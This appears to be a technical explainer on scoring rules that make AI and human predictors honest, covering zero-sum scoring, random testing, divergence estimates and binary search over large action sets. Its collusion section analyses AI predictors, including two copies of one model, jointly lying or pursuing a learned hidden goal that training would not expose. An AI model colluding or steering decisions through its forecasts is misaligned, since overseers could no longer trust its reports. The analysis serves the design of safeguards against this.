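| Pessimistic, with ties going to B | No report helps | B | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 and 0 | A | 0.25 |
| One predictor at random | 0.5 and 0.25 | A or B, equally likely | 0.125 |

### Is the zero-sum rule the only one that works?

Several decision rules work with the zero-sum score, but Hudson argues that no other symmetric score would work. Under the 2024 version of the uniqueness theorem, if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be the predictor's own score minus the average of the other predictors' scores, plus a constant.

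This wording was too broad. The 2024 definition of quasi-strict properness concerned only which reports are equilibria, and a score can be changed to treat disagreement differently without creating new equilibria. For example, suppose the decision-maker multiplies both of two predictors' payments by 1 + 10(p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are their reports for the action taken. An honest predictor still expects at least zero, and more than zero against a rival who is wrong, so the proof of the main theorem still holds. But the new payment is no longer a difference between two ordinary scores, and it rewards exaggeration when a rival is wrong. If the decision-maker takes A and the rival reported 0.2, an honest report of 0.5 has an expected payment of 0.171, while a report of 0.6 has one of 0.208.

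The AAAI version closes this gap by changing the definition. For any action taken, honesty about that action must now be strictly better than any other report, whatever the other predictors say. The multiplied score fails this requirement. Hudson also restricts the theorem to scoring rules that can meet the definition, with a suitable decision rule, for any complete and transitive preferences. The new version also allows any amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports, where the earlier version allowed only a constant. A predictor can't influence that amount, so it doesn't affect the predictor's incentives.

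Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems, and that developers would have to build in the zero-sum score deliberately. The theorem supports this only for scores that treat all outcomes and all predictors alike. It doesn't cover payment by results, which treats outcomes differently. It also doesn't cover the arrangement in which one adviser recommends an action and another forecasts its outcome, because the two advisers are scored by different rules.

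### Does payment by results need a utility function?

Using a recommender and a forecaster also produces the best action and an honest forecast of its outcome, even if the two advisers know different things. Caspar Oesterheld, who developed the theory of payment by results with Vincent Conitzer, has asked what the zero-sum score adds.

Hudson answers that the zero-sum score doesn't require the decision-maker to specify a utility function. Hudson argues that anyone who could write down the right utility function could skip the predictions and train an AI system to maximise it.

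Oesterheld replies that payment by results doesn't require a utility function in advance either. The decision-maker can proceed as follows:

1. The adviser reports a distribution of outcomes for every action.
2. The decision-maker compares the distributions using its own judgement and takes the action it likes best.
3. It sees what happens, decides how good the outcome is, and pays the adviser a share of that value.

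The decision-maker then has to assign a number to only one outcome, after it has occurred. This answers the objection about specifying values in advance, but Hudson points out that an action might change what the decision-maker values or its ability to report those values honestly. For example, an adviser could recommend a merger that puts the adviser's friends in charge of judging it. A zero-sum score, by contrast, requires only a record of which outcome occurred.

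Oesterheld and Hudson also disagree about which judgements are harder to make. Oesterheld argues that judging one actual outcome is much easier than comparing whole distributions, which can be enormous in realistic cases. A decision-maker who maximises expected utility has to weigh every outcome that might occur under every action. Oesterheld also worries that predictors will look for actions whose distributions look good to a human judge, whether or not they are good. Hudson thinks it is much safer for a person to look at the predicted outcomes and choose than to leave the choice to a formula, which might omit something important. This assumes that the person can tell from the predictions what would happen.

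Oesterheld responds that a person can choose from distributions under both methods, so this consideration doesn't favour either. The procedure is indeed available under both, but the distributions may differ in quality. An adviser rewarded by results can leave dangerous side effects out of its report without losing any reward, as long as the expected utility it reports is right. Oesterheld notes an exception: if the adviser doesn't know what the decision-maker values, it can't tell which errors would leave its reward unchanged, so it has to be honest about everything. Zero-sum predictors have to describe the chosen action correctly even if they know the decision-maker's values perfectly.

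### Which preferences each method can serve

The zero-sum score works for any complete and transitive ranking of distributions, including rankings that no single adviser could serve. Suppose a company prefers any project with at most a 1% risk of bankruptcy to any project with a higher risk, and otherwise prefers higher expected profit. Project X earns a certain profit of 10. Project Y earns 15 with probability 0.98 and loses 100, bankrupting the company, with probability 0.02. The expected profit is 10 for X and 12.7 for Y.

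An adviser with a share of the profit recommends Y, against the company's wishes. A larger penalty for bankruptcy would fix this case, but no single penalty reproduces the 1% limit for every set of projects. The company's preferences also fail Chen and colleagues' test for a single adviser, because they change abruptly at 1% and a convex function can't jump in that way. With two predictors and a zero-sum score, the company looks at the predicted risk of bankruptcy and chooses X. The doctor who prefers to toss a coin could use the same method.

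Oesterheld accepts that the zero-sum score works for more kinds of preferences, but he doesn't think this matters much because he finds expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives. Limits on the probability of disaster are common in practice, though, and a company with such a limit needs an accurate estimate of that probability even if an economist would prefer a different rule.

The zero-sum score gets this flexibility by assuming shared knowledge. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a limit on what several advisers with private information can reveal. Suppose that, after the others have reported, one adviser's private information could still imply anything about the actions. Then any mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium and leads to the best action must pay this adviser by a rule that would also be proper for a single adviser. Such a rule can't strictly reward the adviser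 for revealing anything about the chosen action beyond its expected utility, and it can't let the adviser profit from the project's failure.

Zero-sum scoring breaks both conditions. It strictly rewards a correct distribution, and the more pessimistic predictor in a bet gains if the action fails. It can break them because all the predictors have the same information, so once one has reported truthfully, the others have no information to add.

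### Could the predictors collude?

Two predictors who talk to each other might agree to lie. Competitors in many markets have good reason to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) describes how sellers who meet repeatedly can sustain prices above the competitive level in equilibrium by threatening to punish each other. The sellers share the extra profit, and each fears that cheating would start a price war.

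Zero-sum predictors have neither motive. Their payments always add up to zero, so no agreement can raise the total. Threats don't work either, because an honest predictor expects at least zero in every round whatever its rivals do. The recommender and the forecaster lack this protection because they can both gain from a bribe. Coordination can even help the decision-maker, as it did when two predictors together broke the false consensus of three.

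Predictors have a reason to collude if they want something besides their score. Suppose each privately gains 0.05 if the decision-maker takes B, and they agree to report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. Either could break the agreement by reporting 0.5 for A. It would expect to gain 0.09 from its rival and lose the 0.05, so the agreement would collapse. If each gained 0.15 from B instead, the agreement would hold. The decision-maker could then multiply all payments by ten, raising the gain from breaking the agreement to 0.9.

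Larger payments don't prevent lying if the predictors can make a binding agreement. Under the zero-sum score, predictors that give identical reports get zero whether they lie or tell the truth, so even a tiny private interest in B makes a joint lie worthwhile.

The same problem could arise with two copies of one AI model. Johannes Treutlein, who has written with Oesterheld about predictions that influence their own outcome, sees no reason in principle why a single model couldn't play both predictors, since both have the same objective. But if each copy assumes its rival's report will match its own, every report gets a net score of zero and honesty has no advantage. Treutlein's formulation avoids this during training by holding the rival's score fixed while improving the model's own prediction. This doesn't guarantee that a capable model would keep treating its copy's report as fixed when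 it later reasons about what to say.

AI predictors might also learn a goal other than their score and cooperate to pursue it. One reply is that training would correct predictors that regularly gave up score for such a goal, so any cooperation would have to be rare or start suddenly. But if both predictors report 0.2 for A, neither gives up any score, so training has nothing to correct. Training would expose the lie only by trying reports for A high enough to change the decision.

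## Testing predictions for actions that are not taken

Zero-sum scoring makes predictors honest about the action the decision-maker takes, but it lets them be wrong about the others. Those errors do no harm if the decision-maker only wants to choose well once and is sure it can carry out its choice, but often it needs accurate predictions about the other actions too. If the best action turns out to be impossible, it needs to know which of the others is best. The hospital in the intensive care example may want to know how many patients would die without extra care, because the benefit of the care is the difference between the death rates with and without it.

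Hudson gives the example of developers training an AI system that proposes actions. They want to reward each proposal according to how well it would turn out, but they can carry out only one at a time, so they reward the others according to their predicted outcomes. If those predictions are wrong, the system learns to propose the wrong actions.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can strictly reward a single predictor for honesty about every action when the choice is deterministic. A decision-maker with one predictor therefore has to choose partly at random to create that incentive.

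### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, construct a score that works whenever the choice has full support. The decision-maker draws an action at random, with probabilities that may depend on the report, and then pays

payment = score for the prediction about the action taken ÷ probability of taking that action.

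Let d_A and d_B be the probabilities of taking A and B, and let S_A and S_B be the scores the predictor expects if the decision-maker takes each one. The expected payment is

d_A × (S_A / d_A) + d_B × (S_B / d_B) = S_A + S_B.

The choice probabilities cancel, so the predictor expects the same payment as if the decision-maker could take both actions and check both predictions. The predictor can still influence the choice, but it gains nothing by doing so. If the underlying score is strictly proper, each term is highest only for an honest report, so the predictor does best only by reporting honestly on both actions. The same calculation works for any number of actions.

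In the two-action example, suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the better report with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. After an honest report, its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.4975, which is 0.0025 lower than if it always took A. It divides the score by the probability of the action it took, so the score barely changes when it takes A (divided by 0.99) but becomes a hundred times larger when it takes B (divided by 0.01).

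Under the Brier score, an honest predictor's expected payment is −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. If it reports 0.2 for A, the decision-maker takes B 99% of the time, but the expected payment falls to −0.34 − 0.1875 = −0.5275. The lie lowers the expected payment by the full 0.09, even though the decision-maker tests it by taking A only 1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing its mark by that chance, so a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

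The decision-maker can read the report before setting the probability of taking each action, because the expected payment is the same for any probabilities above zero. The predictor only has to believe that every action could be taken and that the payment will use the right probability.

### Why a small random test isn't enough by itself

Under the ordinary score, the risk of exposure can be too small to deter a false report. Suppose the decision-maker chooses with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 as before but uses the plain Brier score. An honest predictor expects a score of about −0.249, while one that reports 0.2 for A expects about −0.189. Steering the decision-maker towards B raises the predictor's expected score by about 0.061. The false report about A lowers its score by 0.09 if the decision-maker takes A, but this now happens only 1% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.0009.

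More frequent tests would eventually work. Let ε be the probability of taking the action with the worse report. The predictor's best lie is to report almost the same number for both actions, just above 0.25 if ε is small, with B very slightly ahead. Comparing this lie with honesty shows that honesty is better only if

3ε − ε² > 1,

which requires ε to be above about 0.38. The decision-maker would then succeed only about 40% of the time, compared with 49.75% when it divides the score and tests B once in a hundred decisions.

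### What rare tests cost

Dividing by a small probability makes the payments very uneven. If the decision-maker takes B, a predictor who honestly reported 0.25 gets −6.25 if B fails and −56.25 if it succeeds. The decision-maker can add one to every Brier score before dividing so that the predictor never owes money, but may then have to pay up to 100 for a single prediction. The theory assumes that the predictor cares only about its expected payment, but many people would not accept such a gamble.

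Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the worst-case cost has no upper limit if the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. Their result is for markets with many traders, but the arithmetic for one predictor is similar. A budget therefore limits how rare the tests can be. If the underlying score can reach 1 and the decision-maker can afford to pay 100, every action needs a probability of at least 0.01. With 20 actions, the favourite can have a probability of at most 0.81. With more than 100 actions, no choice rule fits the budget. Since the expected payment doesn't depend on the probabilities, Chen and colleagues recommend giving each action the smallest probability the budget allows and the remainder to the favourite.

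Some scores avoid large payments by testing unpromising actions less often and also giving them less weight. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give an example in which the decision-maker takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. With reports p_A and p_B, it pays

2(p_A + p_B) − p_A² − p_B² after a success, −p_A² − p_B² after a failure.

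If the true probabilities are q_A and q_B, the expected payment simplifies to

q_A² + q_B² − (p_A − q_A)² − (p_B − q_B)²,

so honesty about both actions is again uniquely optimal. No payment is above 2 or below −2. However, after an honest report in the two-action example, the decision-maker takes A only two thirds of the time and succeeds with probability 0.417. The score also rewards success, so it treats the outcomes differently.

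Under this rule, the decision-maker never takes an action with a reported success probability of zero. So with a single predictor, a strict incentive for honesty doesn't always require giving every action some chance. These exceptions are of little practical use, because Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that any report that rules out an action has another report as close to it as you like that gives every action some chance.

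### Committing to actions nobody wants

A decision-maker may be unwilling to carry out the test. Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who is choosing between two software developers and would have to risk hiring the slower one to keep the predictor honest. They call this "simply not credible behavior". If the predictor expects the manager to hire the faster developer even when the random draw selects the slower one, it has no reason to predict the slower developer's performance accurately, because it expects nobody to check.

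In the intensive care example, a test probability of 1% would mean withholding extra care from 100 of every 10,000 patients. About 70 of those 100 would die because of the test. Full support requires giving every action in the set some chance of being taken, including one that would bankrupt a company. The decision-maker could remove the terrible actions before asking for predictions, but it may have asked for predictions because it didn't know which actions were terrible.

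Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability with which they would take each action. If the decision-maker divides by the wrong probabilities, the terms don't cancel and the predictor may again gain by steering the choice. Hudson also points out that, in AI training, the amount of data needed grows without limit as tests become rarer. For example, an action with a probability of 1% provides an average of one observation per hundred decisions.

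Random tests are easiest to accept when all the options are tolerable, as when a company chooses between two web page designs. They become harder to accept the more safety depends on the predictions.

### Estimating how wrong the forecast was

The expected Brier loss is the sum of (p − q)², called the divergence, and q(1 − q), where p is the predicted probability and q is the true one. Only the second term gives the predictor an incentive to steer the outcome, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the divergence and penalise the predictor for that alone.

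Suppose the decision-maker takes the same action in n similar cases and succeeds in a fraction s of them. If the predictor reported p, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The first part alone would be too large on average, because s differs from the true probability q by chance even when the forecast is right. This variation adds q(1 − q)/n to the first part on average. The second part has the same average, so subtracting it leaves an expected penalty of (p − q)², whatever the value of q.

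For example, if the forecast was 0.5 and the action succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, the penalty is

(0.4 − 0.5)² − (0.4 × 0.6)/9 = 0.010 − 0.027 = −0.017.

An estimate of a squared error can be negative even though the true value can't, and here the negative estimate gives the predictor a small bonus. Seven successes would have led to a penalty of 0.017. If the true probability is 0.5, the bonuses and penalties for a forecast of 0.5 average out to zero over many batches of trials.

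The method is easier to understand with two trials. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the outcome minus the forecast. With two trials, the formula multiplies the two errors. If the forecast is right, each error averages zero and neither affects the other, so their product also averages zero. If the forecast is too low or too high, both errors average above zero or both average below it, so their product is positive on average. With more trials, the formula averages this product over all pairs. It needs at least two trials, because with one it would divide by zero.

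Under the max rule, the predictor in the two-action example no longer gains by steering towards B, but it loses nothing by reporting 0.2 for A, since the decision-maker then takes only B. Random choice fixes this, and it no longer requires dividing by the probabilities. If the decision-maker takes the less promising action 1% of the time, reporting 0.2 for A lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.0009 and brings no benefit. Honesty about every action is therefore uniquely optimal if the decision-maker gives every action a positive probability, although the incentive is weak for actions the decision-maker rarely takes.

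The decision-maker also doesn't need to know its own choice probabilities. Dividing the score by them requires exact values, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate could replace them. In simulations with 2 to 46 trials, they compared a correct forecast with one 0.2 too high for both actions. The simulations confirmed that their estimate of the divergence is right on average even in small samples. Simpler estimates that put the observed frequencies directly into the formulas, including one for the divided score, were biased in small samples, but the bias disappeared as the samples grew.

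A single estimate can still be far off. With ten trials and an honest forecast of 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.037, almost as large as the expected penalty of 0.04 for a forecast that is wrong by 0.2. This noise doesn't weaken the incentive for a predictor that maximizes its expected payment, but it makes one batch a poor basis for judging a predictor.

The requirement of at least two trials per action is more limiting when tests are rare. If a hospital tries a treatment on a random 1% of its patients, it has about a one in four chance of trying it at least twice among 100 patients. It would need about 470 patients to raise that chance to 95%.

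The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company runs the same campaign in ten cities, and the state of the economy makes it succeed everywhere or fail everywhere, with equal probability. An honest forecast of 0.5 then gets a penalty of 0.25 either way, because all ten errors are the same. The method removes luck that varies between trials but not luck that all the trials share, so the predictor would again prefer campaigns that don't depend on the economy.

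### Using a rival's score instead of repeated trials

A second predictor can remove the same term, q(1 − q), after a single trial. The term cancels under the zero-sum Brier score, so a predictor facing a rival that honestly reports q has an expected score of −(p − q)². This is the negative of the divergence because it is a score rather than a penalty. Luck that affects both predictors equally also cancels, since they face the same outcome.

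The expected score matches the divergence only if the rival is honest about the action taken. The zero-sum theorem guarantees this honesty in equilibrium for the best action, but not for the actions the decision-maker rejects. Reports on rejected actions can be wrong only up to a limit, because a rival could profit from a larger error by getting the decision-maker to take the misdescribed action. Hudson notes this limit without calculating it, but a short derivation gives it for two outcomes.

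Suppose there are two predictors, the decision-maker uses the optimistic rule, and the best action succeeds with probability 0.5. Both predictors report 0.5 for it. Predictor 1 reports r for another action, X, whose true probability is q. To expose the error, predictor 2 has to get the decision-maker to take X, so it must report slightly more than 0.5 for X. That report is false too. Under the Brier score, predictor 2 expects almost

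(r − q)² − (0.5 − q)².

Predictor 2 gains only if predictor 1's report is further from the truth than its own exaggeration. In equilibrium, r can therefore differ from q by at most 0.5 − q, which gives

2q − 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 0.5,

assuming that ties go to the best action. A report can't be below zero either. If X truly succeeds with probability 0.4, its reported probability must be between 0.3 and 0.5. If the true probability is 0.25, as for action B in the two-action example, any report from 0 to 0.5 can survive.

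The log score is stricter about reports that are far too low. Predictor 2 now gains unless

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r) ≥ ln 0.5.

For q = 0.25, this is the same as r(1 − r)³ ≥ 1/16, which rules out reports below about 0.08. The table compares the two scores when the best action succeeds with probability 0.5.

| True probability of the rejected action | Reports that can survive, Brier score | Reports that can survive, log score |
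| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.5 | 0.305 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

Under either score, predictions are most reliable for actions nearly as good as the best one, because a rival can expose an error by exaggerating only slightly. For poor actions, the log score rules out little except predictions that failure is nearly certain. Neither score prevents predictors from making a poor action look almost as good as the best one. Hudson notes that the best score depends on the decision-maker's preferences and the probabilities it expects to encounter.

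Adding predictors can loosen the limits on how wrong a report can be. With three predictors, each one's payment depends on the average score of its two rivals, so a predictor that exposes a single mistaken rival gains only half as much as it would with one rival. If only one of the three is wrong about an action with a true probability of 0.4, that predictor can report a probability as low as 0.26 under the Brier score.

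These limits may not be enough to rank the rejected actions. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5, B with 0.25 and C with 0.4, and both predictors report 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.35 for C. Neither predictor can gain by changing its report. If A unexpectedly becomes unavailable, the decision-maker will choose B, although C is much better.

### Taking the action that predictors disagree about

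With two or more predictors, the decision-maker can get honest predictions for every action without leaving anything to chance. Hudson's disagreement-seeking rule works as follows:

1. If the predictors disagree about any action, take one of the actions they disagree about.
2. If they agree about every action, take the one with the best prediction.

With the zero-sum score, this rule has only one equilibrium, in which every predictor is honest about every action and the decision-maker takes the best one. Suppose a predictor makes a false report about any action. Another predictor can switch to reporting honestly about every action. The two then disagree about at least one action, so the decision-maker takes an action that predictors disagree about. The honest predictor is right about that action and at least one rival is wrong, so the honest predictor expects a positive payment. Since every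 equilibrium payment is zero, the original reports were not an equilibrium.

In the last example, predictor 2 could now correct the report for B from 0.45 to 0.25. The decision-maker would take B, and predictor 2 would expect to gain 0.04. In equilibrium the decision-maker never takes B, but the predictors know that it would take B if they disagreed. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single predictor with no one to disagree with.

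The rule fails if the predictors make even tiny errors. If two predictors both report 0.5 for A but report 0.25 and 0.26 for B, the decision-maker takes B, although both predict that A is about twice as likely to succeed. When every report contains a little noise, the predictors disagree about every action, and the rule may select any of them. Hudson says that the choice then has no relation to the decision-maker's preferences. The optimistic rule and the averaging rule are much less sensitive to errors, because a small prediction error normally still leads to an action that is close to the best.

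Two obvious fixes each lose part of the benefit. The decision-maker could take the best-looking action among those in dispute, but if every action is in dispute, it takes the best-looking action overall and never tests the others. It could instead ignore differences of up to, say, 0.1. Two predictors could then both be wrong about an action by as much as 0.05 under the Brier score, because neither would gain by changing its report enough to trigger a test. Predictors with different information might also disagree by much more than 0.1 about an action that both consider terrible.

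### Random choice among acceptable actions

A more practical compromise is to test only the actions that the decision-maker would be willing to take. Chen and Kash show that this is possible with one predictor. Suppose a third action, C, succeeds with probability 0.05, and the decision-maker tosses a fair coin between the two actions with the highest reported probabilities. If those reports are p₁ and p₂, and p is the report for the action that the coin selects, the decision-maker pays

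4p − p₁² − p₂² after a success, −p₁² − p₂² after a failure.

An honest predictor's expected payment is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125. If it steers the decision-maker into tossing a coin between A and C, its expected payment is at most 0.2525. It therefore reports honestly about A and B, and the decision-maker never has to risk C. This payment again depends on which outcome the decision-maker prefers.

Hudson shows that the zero-sum score allows the same kind of choice with a symmetric score. The decision-maker still goes by the most favourable prediction for each action, but then draws at random among some of the actions. The method for choosing the probabilities has to satisfy three conditions:

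- If a predictor makes an action look better, that action doesn't lose its chance of selection.
- If a predictor makes an action look worse, no other action loses its chance.
- If an action has no chance both before and after a predictor changes its prediction for it, the change doesn't affect the probabilities of the other actions.

Under the first two conditions, every predictor is honest in equilibrium about every action that has a chance of being chosen. If the third condition also holds, the decision-maker chooses each action with the same probability as if every predictor had been honest about every action. Occasionally trying the worst-looking action would violate the first condition, because a predictor could prevent a test of that action by predicting a good outcome for it.

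A cut-off satisfies all three conditions. Suppose the decision-maker considers an action acceptable if at least one predictor gives it a success probability of 0.2 or more. It takes the best-looking action 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other acceptable actions, if there are any. Suppose the reports are in equilibrium and predictor 2 then becomes completely honest. By the same reasoning as when the decision-maker believes one predictor at random, predictor 1 must be right about every action the decision-maker might then take. Those actions include every truly acceptable action, because predictor 2 now reports it as acceptable, and every action that predictor 1 calls acceptable. Predictor 1 is therefore honest about all acceptable actions and doesn't call any unacceptable action acceptable. The same argument applies to predictor 2.

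With A at 0.5, B at 0.25 and C at 0.05, the decision-maker takes A 99% of the time, takes B 1% of the time and never takes C. Both predictors report the truth about A and B. Their reports for C can be wrong but must be below 0.2, so the decision-maker at least learns that C is unacceptable. With the zero-sum score, the decision-maker doesn't have to divide any payment by a probability.

However, the incentives can be small. A predictor that reports 0.45 for B in this example loses 0.04 if the decision-maker takes B, but only 0.0004 on average. To strengthen the incentives, the decision-maker has to test B more often or scale up all the payments.

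This method makes commitment much easier, since the decision-maker risks only actions that it would accept if it knew the truth. But the method excludes terrible actions only in equilibrium. Because the decision-maker believes the most favourable prediction, it will sometimes take C if even one predictor mistakenly reports 0.21 for it. If that predictor reports 0.6, the decision-maker will take C 99% of the time.

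## Searching a large set of actions by splitting it

The methods so far require a prediction about every action and compare all the predictions at once. This is manageable for a hospital choosing between two treatments, but many action sets have to be enormous, because a prediction can influence any detail that an action's description leaves open.

### Loosely described actions

Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a prediction about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order there. If they are told they won't enjoy a restaurant, they may order something cheap there and then not enjoy the meal.

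Suppose a diner is choosing between pizza and a burger. She would enjoy pizza with probability 0.6 at a good restaurant and 0.2 at a cheap stand, and the burger with probability 0.3. If she gets pizza, she pays for the good restaurant only if the prediction for pizza is at least 0.5. So "get pizza" has two honest predictions, 0.6 and 0.2, because each would be right if she read it and got pizza.

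A single predictor scored with the Brier score has an incentive to report the lower prediction. Its expected score is −0.24 if it reports 0.6 and she gets pizza, but −0.21 if it reports 0.2 and she gets the burger. Getting the burger instead of pizza halves her chance of enjoying lunch, even though every prediction was honest.

Zero-sum scoring would help here. If two predictors both reported 0.2 for pizza, either could expect to gain 0.16 by reporting 0.6, which would send her to the good restaurant under the optimistic rule. But the predictors can't send her to a restaurant she wouldn't choose whatever they predicted for "get pizza". If she would enjoy a third pizzeria with probability 0.9 but would never think of going there, no honest report can reflect that.

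In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecast can affect the outcome through the choice of pizzeria, a path that the action doesn't block. Their theory allows predictions that are conditional on several variables, so the diner can block the path by including the restaurant and the dish in the description of the action. Each added detail leaves less for the prediction to influence but multiplies the number of actions. Five cuisines with ten restaurants each and 20 dishes per restaurant make 1,000 actions. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018) point out in *On path independent stochastic choice* that a menu with n items offers 2ⁿ possible meals, more than a million for a menu of 20.

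### Halving the set

Hudson proposes a binary search:

1. Split the action set into two halves.
2. Ask the predictors what will happen if the search continues within each half.
3. Keep the half with the better prediction.
4. Repeat until one action is left, and take it.

Suppose there are eight actions with these chances of success:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
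| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

With honest predictions, the search takes three rounds:

| Round | One half | Other half | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D: 0.5 | E, F, G, H: 0.45 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B: 0.5 | C, D: 0.1 | A, B |
| 3 | A: 0.5 | B: 0.25 | A |

Actions E to H have a higher mean value (0.4) than A to D (0.225). But the honest prediction for A to D is 0.5, because a search within that half would end at A.

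Both versions of Hudson's paper have a misprint in the algorithm, which gives the decision rule the predictions for the same half twice. The corrected step is

𝒜 ← D(p_A₁, p_A₂),

where D is the decision rule, p_A₁ and p_A₂ are the predictions for the two halves, and 𝒜 is the set that the search keeps.

Doubling the number of actions adds only one round. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million actions take 20 comparisons, whereas finding the best of a million separate predictions takes 999,999. This is much less work for a decision-maker who finds it hard to compare whole distributions. The predictors don't benefit in the same way, because to predict the outcome of a search among 500,000 actions, they have to know which action the decision-maker would choose, and that requires knowing its preferences as well as the facts.

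"Continue within this half" is itself a loosely described action, and it is safe only because the decision-maker asks for new predictions to fill in the details. If the diner chooses pizza in the first round, she has to use new predictions about each pizzeria to choose one. If she instead goes to the cheap stand because the earlier prediction for pizza was disappointing, that prediction has again influenced its own outcome.

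### Why the prediction for a half describes its best action

Hudson proves that the search finds the best action. The argument is simplest if a different pair of predictors reports in each round, so that each predictor cares about only one payment. It works backwards from the last round:

- In the last round, there are two single actions. By the zero-sum theorem, in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the better one and both predictors are right about it.
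- In the round before, the predictors know that the last round will end at the best action in whichever half the decision-maker keeps. Continuing within a half therefore has the same distribution of outcomes as taking its best action. The decision-maker again has two options with fixed distributions, so the same theorem applies.
- Repeating this step covers every earlier round.

In equilibrium, the prediction for each half the decision-maker keeps therefore describes the best action in that half. The prediction for a discarded half can still be somewhat wrong. In the first round of the example, any report from 0.4 to 0.5 for actions E to H could be part of an equilibrium under the Brier score.

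The decision-maker pays the predictors only after taking the last remaining action and seeing the outcome. It then scores each pair's prediction for the half it kept in that pair's round. Every half it kept contains the action it took, so one outcome is enough to score all the rounds.

### Paying the same predictors for several rounds

Using the same two predictors in every round would require fewer predictors, but a report in one round could then affect a predictor's score in another. Hudson therefore has to set the constant in the zero-sum score to zero for the search. The constant is harmless in a single decision, but adding it in every round would reward the predictors for making the search longer.

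For example, suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The decision-maker first compares A with the set of B and C, and pays each predictor a fee of 1 per round on top of the zero-sum score. If both predictors report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for the set of B and C, the search takes two rounds and each predictor earns 2. A predictor that corrected its report for A would gain 0.09 from its rival but lose the second fee, so both would keep misreporting. Paying a single fee for the whole search avoids this.

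The AAAI version's added term, which depends on the other predictors' reports, must also be zero. A predictor can't influence those reports within a round, but it can steer the search towards a half about which the other predictors will later report something different.

With nothing added, a predictor expects to earn zero from honest play in the later rounds, whichever half the decision-maker keeps. But it can still gain by combining lies in different rounds, because disagreeing with its rival in an early round is in effect a bet, and it still holds that bet when it reports in the last round.

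In the example with eight actions, suppose predictor 1 always reports honestly. Predictor 2 gives a probability of 0.25 to each set that contains B, then exaggerates B's chances in the last round. Under the optimistic rule, the decision-maker still keeps the sets containing A and B in the first two rounds, because of predictor 1's reports, and then takes B. The Brier scores are:

| Prediction scored | Predictor 1's report | Predictor 2's report | Predictor 2's expected payment |
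| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.51 | −0.0676 |

Predictor 2 expects to gain about 0.057 in total, so honesty by both predictors throughout is not an equilibrium. Predictor 2 loses less by lying in the last round than it gains from the two earlier bets. It expects to gain from those bets because B is less likely to succeed than A.

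Hudson's algorithm doesn't require separate predictors in each round, but this example shows that it should. A new pair of predictors has no earlier bets to protect, so the backward argument holds. A search through a million actions would then need 40 predictors, or 40 copies of an AI model that each optimize only their own round's score.

### Naming the action in advance

Hudson also shows that a single comparison can be enough. Before the search starts, a separate predictor predicts which action the decision-maker will take. The decision-maker compares that action with the set of all the others, and searches that set only if the prediction for it is better.

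Suppose the predictor names A in the example with eight actions. The best of the other actions is E, so the decision-maker compares 0.5 for A with 0.45 for E and takes A, and the predictor is right. If the predictor names E instead, the decision-maker compares 0.45 for E with 0.5 for A, which is now in the other set. The decision-maker searches that set and ends at A, so the predictor is wrong. The predictor is also wrong if it names any of the remaining actions, so the best action is the only fixed point.

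If the predictor names the wrong action, the search therefore takes longer but reaches the same decision. With a million actions, it would take 21 comparisons instead of one. If the predictor named the right action 90% of the time, the search would take three comparisons on average.

Since the name doesn't influence which action the decision-maker finally takes, the predictor needs only an ordinary reward for being right, with no rival. However, it must not also take part in the comparisons. If it did, it could name B, report 0.51 for B, lose about 0.07 in the comparison, and collect the reward for naming the action the decision-maker took.

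### When the way of splitting matters

Under the max rule, any way of splitting the set leads to the best action. The decision-maker can group actions at random or settle one detail at a time. Hudson suggests that a diner could first choose the cuisine, then the restaurant and then the dish. The only benefit of splitting the set into equal halves is that it keeps the number of rounds low.

Economists call this property path independence. Plott studied it for choices from finite sets in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973). As Ahn and colleagues explain it, if you would choose x from one set and y from another, then your choice between x and y is also your choice from the two sets combined. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences satisfies this, but a committee may not. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The committee ends up with C if it first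 compares A with B, and with A if it first compares B with C, so whoever decides how to split the set also decides the result.

The split also matters if the decision-maker chooses at random, with better actions more likely. Suppose three actions, A, B and C, are equally good. If the decision-maker compares all three at once, each has a probability of 1/3. If the decision-maker first chooses between A and the pair B and C, the two options look equally good, so A has a probability of 1/2. The other 1/2 is then split equally between B and C, giving them 1/4 each.

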